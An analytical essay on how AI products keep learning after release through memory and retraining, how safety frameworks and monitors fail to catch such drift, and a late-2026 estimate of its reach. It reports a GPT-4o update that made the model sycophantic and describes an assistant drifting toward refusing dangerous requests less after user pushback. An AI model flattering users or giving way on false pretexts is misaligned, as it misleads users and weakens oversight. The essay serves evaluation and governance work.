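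The index's bigger limitation for estimating learning is that none of its 100 indicators covers memory or how often live use changes the weights. A company earns the change-log point by listing each version's new features, fixes and improvements, whether or not it explains which of them came from users' data. The models are also old, because the index scored each company on its flagship of May 2025. OpenAI removed o3 from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, Forkast reported.

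### What a version name fixes

Developers can call an OpenAI model by a general name or a dated one. A general name such as "gpt-4" points to the latest release, so OpenAI switches developers who use it to each new version. A dated name such as "gpt-4-0613" points to a frozen version, and OpenAI promises that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Stanford CRFM records that OpenAI gives developers at least three months' notice, and often six, before it withdraws a dated version.

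A researcher who tests a model under its general name in March and again in September may be testing two different models. Under a dated name such as "gpt-4-0613", a lasting change in the answers would be surprising. But the dated name fixes only the model, so an assistant built on it still learns from customers if the developer lets it keep notes about them.

Outsiders can't be as sure what a consumer app is running, because the company can change the model without renaming it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o under that name, including the one that made it sycophantic, which OpenAI hadn't announced in advance. The system prompt, the default amount of reasoning and the memory system can also change while the name in the app's menu stays the same.

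Model retirements make long studies harder. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before removing o3, so anyone comparing a year-old account with a new one on that model had to finish by August.

Cursor's updates were separate checkpoints, and a company could label each one with its release time, even if it couldn't test each one thoroughly. Barez argues in his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that continual learning would make versions meaningless, since nothing marks the point at which a changing model becomes a new one, but that seems too strong for today's systems.

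### Which changes trigger new safety tests

The biggest AI companies have frameworks that set out when they will test models for severe dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, commits the company to reassess a model after release and update its safety report if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The commitment applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act. Other companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice should have similar triggers for reassessment.

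| Change | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- |
| Further training materially changes what the model can do | New assessment and updated report, if the change undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| A new use or integration materially increases risk | The same |
| A serious incident | The same |
| Release of an updated model | Possibly a lighter test |
| Six months pass | For its most capable models, OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
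| ChatGPT saves another note about a user | No trigger listed |

Memory isn't among the listed triggers. A new memory system might count if OpenAI judged it to be an integration that increases risk, but the notes that build up afterwards wouldn't trigger anything by themselves. OpenAI does treat a one-time test of capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, which leaves a margin for the effects of memory but doesn't require anyone to measure them.

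A single small retraining step would rarely count as "material". The six-month check could still catch a gradual change, because OpenAI compares the model's capabilities with those it had when the report was last updated.

However, OpenAI can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It has recently released a version about every seven weeks. If releases were evenly spaced and each improved on the last, the next one would be less than a month away roughly 60% of the time. The new model gets its own tests, but people may keep using the older one.

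The framework also covers only severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. It probably wouldn't cover an update that makes a model flatter people, as one to GPT-4o did. OpenAI has separately promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review between stages. A checkpoint retrained on users' chats would go through these reviews again if OpenAI treats it as a new model. Memory that builds up after release wouldn't trigger a review, because the model has already reached the last stage.

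In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that applied to a loop like Composer's, the company would have to decide whether to count it as one long run or as four or five new ones a day. These rules may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

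### Why a test of a new account can miss later behaviour

Suppose a tester opens a new account and asks an AI assistant for code that exploits a known software flaw, and the assistant refuses. A security consultant has used the same assistant for six months, and it has saved notes that she tests clients' systems with their permission. It may well write the code for her. The tester's result is correct for a new account, but it doesn't apply to the consultant's account or to that of someone who has spent six months pretending to be a consultant.

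Testers can't try every possible history. If there were only 40 facts a memory could hold, each present or absent, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. The order of events matters too, because each answer affects what the user writes next, which affects the next note the product saves to memory.

A model whose weights are updated on conversations with users could come to refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. Barez describes a coding assistant that trains on whether users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking. Over thousands of conversations, the model learns that giving in usually satisfies people, so it refuses less often, even when the reason a user gives is false.

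Automatic monitors may not catch this. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that companies set up their monitors using tests of the released version. As the system changes, a monitor may flag harmless answers and miss new kinds of harmful ones. The release test and the monitor can then fail at the same time, because both depend on the system staying as it was at release.

A short test of learning can also mislead. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, most of the runs with a separate judge would have passed a two-week trial, but their scores had fallen sharply by day 60.

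### Simulated histories and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the long simulated histories described earlier to map the behaviour that a system can develop and how likely ordinary use is to produce it. They would also use them to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will develop, so that someone can intervene.

Evaluators would write some of the histories, including attacks, in advance. Simulated users would produce others by reacting to the system's answers. In the rest, the system would choose its own next step, as an agent does when it picks a tool.

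A second model would make the forecasts. Each of its training examples would contain the system's state at one point, the interactions that followed and the system's later test results. The second model might learn that in accounts with certain notes in month two, the system tends to refuse far fewer dangerous requests by month four. It would also have to indicate how uncertain each forecast was.

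Forecasting may fail if small differences between two histories grow quickly, as they do in weather. If a difference d₀ grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size D after

T = ln(D / d₀) / λ.

Suppose a forecast starts from a measurement accurate to 0.1 points, its error doubles every week, and it is useless once it is wrong by 5 points. The forecast then stays useful for 5.6 weeks, and making the measurement ten times more accurate adds only 3.3 weeks. Nobody knows whether assistants with memory behave this way, and Pacchiardi and colleagues treat it as a question for experiments.

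Mapping has a different problem, because rare histories may lead to behaviour that the simulations never reach. If a fraction q of histories ends badly, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

If one history in a thousand is bad, an outsider would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen histories to have a 95% chance of finding one. In a product with 900 million users, that rate would affect 900,000 people. Finding one bad history would prove that a problem exists, but the problem could still exist if a sample of any size turned up none.

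Developers could reduce these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system accumulates, so that it stays within the period for which forecasts are reliable, and pausing or reversing the learning when forecasts become unreliable. Reversal is fairly simple for memory because a company can restore last month's notes, but the user would lose everything useful saved since then.

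### Drift limits, update logs and continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post proposes rules for systems that learn by updating their weights. One of these, a drift limit, would require a new evaluation whenever a model changed too much from the version evaluators tested. For example, if that version refused 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests and the limit was two percentage points, a later version that refused 95% would need a new evaluation.

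Choosing a measure is the hard part. Distance between weights is a poor one because it leaves out memory, and because a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. A limit on average behaviour can also miss harm to a few people, as standard tests did with the models that Williams and colleagues trained.

Update logs would record what a model learned and when, so outside investigators could trace a problem afterwards, as OpenAI's own staff did with the goblin habit. Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour after release instead of approving it once. They would need lasting access to its weights, data and updates, which is much more than an occasional audit requires.

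Barez also suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and checking after each update that the internal features behind refusals are still there. He says none of these ideas is fully developed. Update logs seem the most practical, because a company already needs much of the information in them to retrain a model.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

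A large company could afford to run simulated histories. For example, 3,000 histories of 180 days, with ten messages a day, would require 5.4 million messages. Giving each copy 500 test questions a month would add 9 million test answers. The total of 14.4 million would be less than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly traffic, even if each of its 900 million weekly users sent only one message a week. If each reply or test answer cost one cent, an outside group would pay about $144,000 for each release.

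Time could be a bigger obstacle for outsiders. OpenAI could speed up ChatGPT's background memory process in a simulation, but a researcher with ordinary accounts might have to run a six-month simulation in real time.

Continuous checks cost more than occasional tests because their cost grows with use. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which shows that continuous checks can be a substantial expense, although this monitoring doesn't look for changes in memory.

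Privacy is a harder objection to answer. Real users' histories are the most realistic, but they contain illnesses, family disputes and employers' secrets. To forecast how one person's assistant will change, a monitor also has to process what the assistant has stored about her. The company could run the monitor itself and publish only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust those totals. Invented users avoid the privacy problem but are less realistic.

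Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic told the index's researchers that it withholds several details about its training data to protect competitive advantages. A very detailed log could also help attackers, since someone who knows exactly which reactions earn a reward can have fake accounts produce them. Giving auditors confidential access would reduce both risks, but it wouldn't help the public check an estimate.

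Filters on a model's answers do not fully replace disclosure and outside checks. They can block plainly dangerous text whatever the system has learned, but they are much less useful against an assistant that agrees with one person slightly more each month, because each answer looks acceptable by itself.

### A checklist for one product

The steps below start with the easiest, and an outsider can sometimes stop early. For instance, if a business contract rules out training on the firm's chats, those chats shouldn't change the model's weights, so the outsider only has to check the product's memory.

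| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the product, plan, country and date | Which settings and policies apply | How the product works on other plans or later on |
| 2. Read the help pages on memory and training | What the company allows itself to do by default | Whether it does it, or how many people opt out |
| 3. Look for user data in system cards, training-data summaries and engineering posts | That users' data went into a model | How much the data changed the model |
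| 4. List the dated releases and announced changes | When known changes happened | Unannounced changes |
| 5. Tell the product a fact, then ask about it in new chats over several weeks | Whether memory works, how soon and for how long | How often memory affects ordinary answers |
| 6. Put the same questions repeatedly to an old account and a new one, with memory on and off | The size of memory's effect in those accounts | The effect for a typical user |
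| 7. Track a dated version through the developer interface | Whether the model behind that name changed | Whether the consumer app changed |
| 8. Track the app in temporary chats that use no memories | Changes that reach users without memory | Whether new weights, a new prompt or something else caused them |
| 9. Ask the company for a comparison with a model trained without the users' data | How much the users' data changed the model | Anything, if the company refuses; the cause then stays unknown |

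## An estimate for late 2026

An outsider who works through the checklist still won't know how many people opt out of training, or how much a model gained from their chats. Any estimate therefore has to mix published figures with guesses. Below, "published" means that a company or measurement firm released the number, "inferred" means that it follows from published numbers, and "assumed" means that it is a guess. For each kind of learning,

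reach = usage × share eligible × share not opted out.

The eligible share is the part of use that the product's rules and design allow it to learn from. Most chats on business accounts, for example, are ineligible for training.

### How many people use these products

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's Adam Fry said the number had grown from one billion in two months, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that this count is monthly.

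OpenAI's agents have far fewer users but are growing faster. Codex and ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step office tasks, together had 10 million weekly users in July (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*, 2026) and more than 35 million by the end of September (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026).

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' counts with estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use from outside. The table adds coding tools and recommenders.

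| Product | Company's own figure | Outside estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1.1 billion a month (May 2026) |
| Gemini | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 662 million a month (May 2026) |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | None found |
| Claude | Not published | 245 million a month (May 2026) |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | None found |
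| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million a week (September 2026) | None found |
| Cursor Tab | Over 400 million requests a day (September 2025) | None found |
| Kuaishou's two main apps | 400 million a day (2025) | None found |
| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | Each passed 1 billion a month by late 2021 | None found |

Adding these up would give a meaningless total, because some counts are weekly and others monthly, and many people use several of the products. The company figures may also be too high. Google reported 900 million monthly Gemini users in May, when Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. If the same gap still exists, Gemini has about 740 million users now.

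Few of ChatGPT's users have business accounts. In November 2025, OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work* reported over 7 million workplace seats, about 0.9% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported over 9 million paying business users. According to Search Engine Land, the same announcement reported 50 million consumer subscribers and 900 million weekly users, so the business share was about 1%.

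The share has probably risen since. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100 million subscribers include both consumers and businesses, and that OpenAI hasn't published the split. If consumer subscriptions are still at 50 million or more, businesses account for at most about 50 million, or 4% of weekly users.

### ChatGPT chats available for training

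The calculation needs the business share of chats, not of people, and someone who uses ChatGPT at work all day probably sends more messages than average. Suppose 2.5% of users have business accounts and each sends twice as many messages as a consumer. Business users then produce

(0.025 × 2) / (0.025 × 2 + 0.975) = 4.9%

of messages. Suppose also that 3% of consumers' chats are temporary ones, which OpenAI doesn't train on. The eligible share is then 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%.

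For the low value, 4% of users have business accounts and send four times as many messages as consumers, and 7% of consumers' chats are temporary, so 80% of chats are eligible. For the high value, 1% of users have business accounts and send no more messages than consumers, and 2% of consumers' chats are temporary, so 97% are eligible. The number of business accounts is inferred, while the message rates and the temporary share are assumed.

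The opt-out rate is purely an assumption, with a central value of 15% because people tend to leave default settings alone. At that rate, 0.92 × 0.85 = 78% of ChatGPT's chats are available for training, equivalent to all the chats of about 940 million weekly users.

| Opt-out rate | Available if 80% is eligible | If 92% is eligible | If 97% is eligible | Equivalent weekly users at 92% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
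| 5% | 76% | 87% | 92% | 1.05 billion |
| 10% | 72% | 83% | 87% | 990 million |
| 15% | 68% | 78% | 82% | 940 million |
| 25% | 60% | 69% | 73% | 830 million |
| 50% | 40% | 46% | 49% | 550 million |

Raising the opt-out rate from 5% to 50% cuts the available share by almost half, whatever the eligible share is. The opt-out rate therefore matters a lot for estimating how many people's conversations OpenAI may use.

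The opt-out rate probably matters much less to the next model. Even if half of users opted out, one chat a week from each remaining user would give OpenAI 550 million chats a week. By comparison, Meta trained its heart predictor on one million conversations. The exception would be if certain kinds of user opted out together. If most doctors and lawyers did, OpenAI would lose conversations that are hard to replace, though the overall rate would barely change.

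If OpenAI trained on one in a hundred of the chats available for training, it would train on 0.8% of all chats. Nobody outside the company knows what fraction of the available chats it actually uses.

For Gemini, the same central shares give 780 million monthly users by Google's count, or about 575 million by Sensor Tower's if the gap between the two counts is the same as in May. Using the lower count reduces the estimate as much as raising the opt-out rate from 15% to 37% would. Claude may have a lower eligible share than either product, since businesses probably make up more of its users.

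### The other kinds of learning

Each cell with three numbers gives the low, central and high values in that order.

| Kind of learning | Usage | Eligible | Not opted out | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory in ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (published) | 70 / 90 / 97% (assumed) | 60 / 85 / 95% (assumed) | 42 / 77 / 92% of users |
| ChatGPT chats for later models | 1.2 billion a week (published) | 80 / 92 / 97% (partly inferred, partly assumed) | 50 / 85 / 95% (assumed) | 40 / 78 / 92% of chats |
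| Retraining within hours, as in Cursor Tab | 0 / 1.5 / 5 million a day (central inferred, others assumed) | 80 / 80 / 95% (assumed) | 85 / 85 / 95% (assumed) | 0 / 1.0 / 4.5 million users |
| Continuous updating of one very large feed | At least 1 billion a month (published) | 70 / 90 / 98% (assumed) | 76 / 95 / 99% (low inferred, others assumed) | 53 / 86 / 97% of use |

The low values combine several pessimistic inputs, and the high values combine several optimistic ones. The inputs in either set are unlikely to all be correct, so the true values are more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

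For memory, "eligible" means the person is signed in to an account that offers the feature. The result is a share of people, but memory changes only some of the answers they get. Fry also said that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, and a stored note about somebody's job or diet won't change the answer to most of those. If memory affects 15% of answers for people who have it on, it affects about 11% of all ChatGPT answers. Using 5% and 40% instead of 15%, with the table's low and high values, gives a range of 2% to 37%.

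That share could grow even if nobody else turned memory on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining than at the start. Established users, who have given ChatGPT the most to remember, therefore send a disproportionate share of its messages.

Cursor's posts about Tab don't include a number of users, so the central value uses the request rate from Tencent's CodeBuddy, where about 10,000 daily users made 2.7 million requests, or 270 each. At that rate, Tab's 400 million requests would have come from about 1.5 million people. Tab made a prediction at every keystroke or cursor movement, so the true number of users may well have been lower. The high value allows for growth and for similar tools that no company has announced. The low value is zero because nobody has confirmed that Tab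 or Composer still learns this quickly.

For recommenders, the eligible share is the share of viewing that comes from a ranked feed rather than from searches or links. The low value for the share of people who haven't opted out, 76%, comes from the 2023 experiment on X, in which roughly a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed. It could be too low, because X may still train on what those people click. The row applies only to platforms that train online, and some large platforms haven't published how often they update.

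### Wide reach and small effects

| Kind of learning | Central reach | Who gets the change | Update delay | Size of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 77% of ChatGPT's users, about 11% of answers | The same user | From the next chat to about a day for Claude; undisclosed for ChatGPT | Factual recall of 82.8%, against 67.9% for the system before it |
| Chats for later models | 78% of ChatGPT's chats available, unknown share used | Everyone who gets the new model | Roughly 3 to 5 months (inferred) | 28% more hearts in Meta's experiment, with less helpful answers |
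| Retraining within hours | 1 million users, if it continues | Everyone on the updated model | 1.5 to 5 hours when last documented | 2% to 3% on Composer's quality measures; 28% higher acceptance rate for Tab |
| Continuous updating | 86% of use of one large feed | The same user, and others through shared weights | Minutes to about an hour | Under 0.5% better accuracy in a simulation; 14% to 18% in one live test |

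The effects in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

Composer shows why the frequency of updates is a poor guide to how much a product learns. In Cursor's test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If that is a relative change, halving them would take 22 successive gains of the same size (0.9687²² ≈ 0.5). A new model generation might do that in one release. Cursor released five versions a day and OpenAI one every two months, but we can't tell from those rates whose model was improving faster.

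The number of users changes the comparison again. Suppose users' chats make the next ChatGPT model 1% less likely to leave somebody dissatisfied (an invented figure), and a fast-learning code editor achieves 3%. With 1.2 billion users for ChatGPT, one million for the editor, and the same rate of complaints per user, ChatGPT's smaller improvement would prevent 400 times as many bad experiences.

### How much progress between releases comes from users

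Anywhere from none to a substantial minority of an assistant's improvement could come from its users. For tests of ability, such as mathematics or programming, a reasonable range is 0% to 20% of the gain between releases, with a central value of 5%. All three numbers are assumptions, but some evidence supports them.

The case for a low figure rests mainly on Anthropic. Until late August 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, and its models were still competitive with those of companies that trained on chats by default, so large amounts of consumer data can't have been essential to progress up to then. Cursor, which had more experience than anyone of learning from live use, emphasised artificial tasks when it described Composer 2.5. Users' data can even make a model worse, so the figure could be below zero. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on rewrites guided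 by complaints lowered the score on complex tasks.

However, Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens from Cursor. Records of how programmers direct an agent and correct its mistakes may be much more useful for training than ordinary chat, and are hard to produce artificially. If so, the share should be higher for coding agents, and it may have grown since 2025. It is probably also higher for tone and style than for mathematics, because users' reactions show directly what people like.

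No company has published a comparison with a model trained without users' data, and even that might not give a single answer, because different kinds of data can teach the same thing. Here is an invented example in which the old model scored 60:

| Training data for the new model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither users' data nor artificial tasks | 62 |
| Users' data only | 68 |
| Artificial tasks only | 69 |
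| Both | 70 |

Removing users' data from the full mixture reduces the ten-point gain by one point, or 10%. Adding it to a model with neither users' data nor artificial tasks brings six points, or 60% of the same gain. Both calculations are correct, but a forecaster who wants to know what would happen if a court banned training on chats should use the first, since the company would still have its artificial tasks.

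The estimate is also difficult because some company records, like OpenAI's for o3, don't separate users' data from paid trainers' data. Complaints that lead staff to fix a problem may also matter more than the training data, though they don't count as learning after release.

### What to track

According to The News in Data, OpenAI tends to update its user count at product events and Google at earnings calls, while Meta hasn't given a total for Meta AI since May 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents data from the Signals series, which covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. If OpenAI published message totals for those plans and for all of ChatGPT, the difference would give the business share directly and replace the weakest part of the eligible figure.

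Other things to watch are the split of paying subscribers, the growth of agents that companies buy for their staff, and the training-data summaries that European law requires. OpenAI's release notes should show when its newest memory system reaches free users.

| Observation | Change to the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI publishes an opt-out rate of 40% | Chats available for training fall from 78% to 55% |
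| Business accounts grow to 20% of ChatGPT's messages | Chats available fall from 78% to 66% |
| A company states that it trains on 1% of available chats | Availability stays the same; chats actually used fall to about 0.8% |
| A company shows that memory affects 30% of answers when it is on | Memory's share of all answers doubles to about 23% |
| Cursor's owner confirms that a coding model still retrains daily or faster | The low value for fast retraining rises above zero |
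| A big assistant starts updating shared weights from live use every day | Fast retraining goes from about a million users to hundreds of millions |
| A company finds that its new model does as well without users' data | The share of progress from users falls towards zero |

The last three are worth separate forecasts with dates, because each depends on a company's decision and could change the estimate within a week. The opt-out rate will probably move slowly unless a company changes its default.

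Growth in users should raise the number of people in the estimate but not the shares. It also isn't evidence that a product is learning from its users. Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Anthropic began training on consumers' chats by default at the start of that period, but it also released several new models and products in those twelve months, and any of them could have attracted users.
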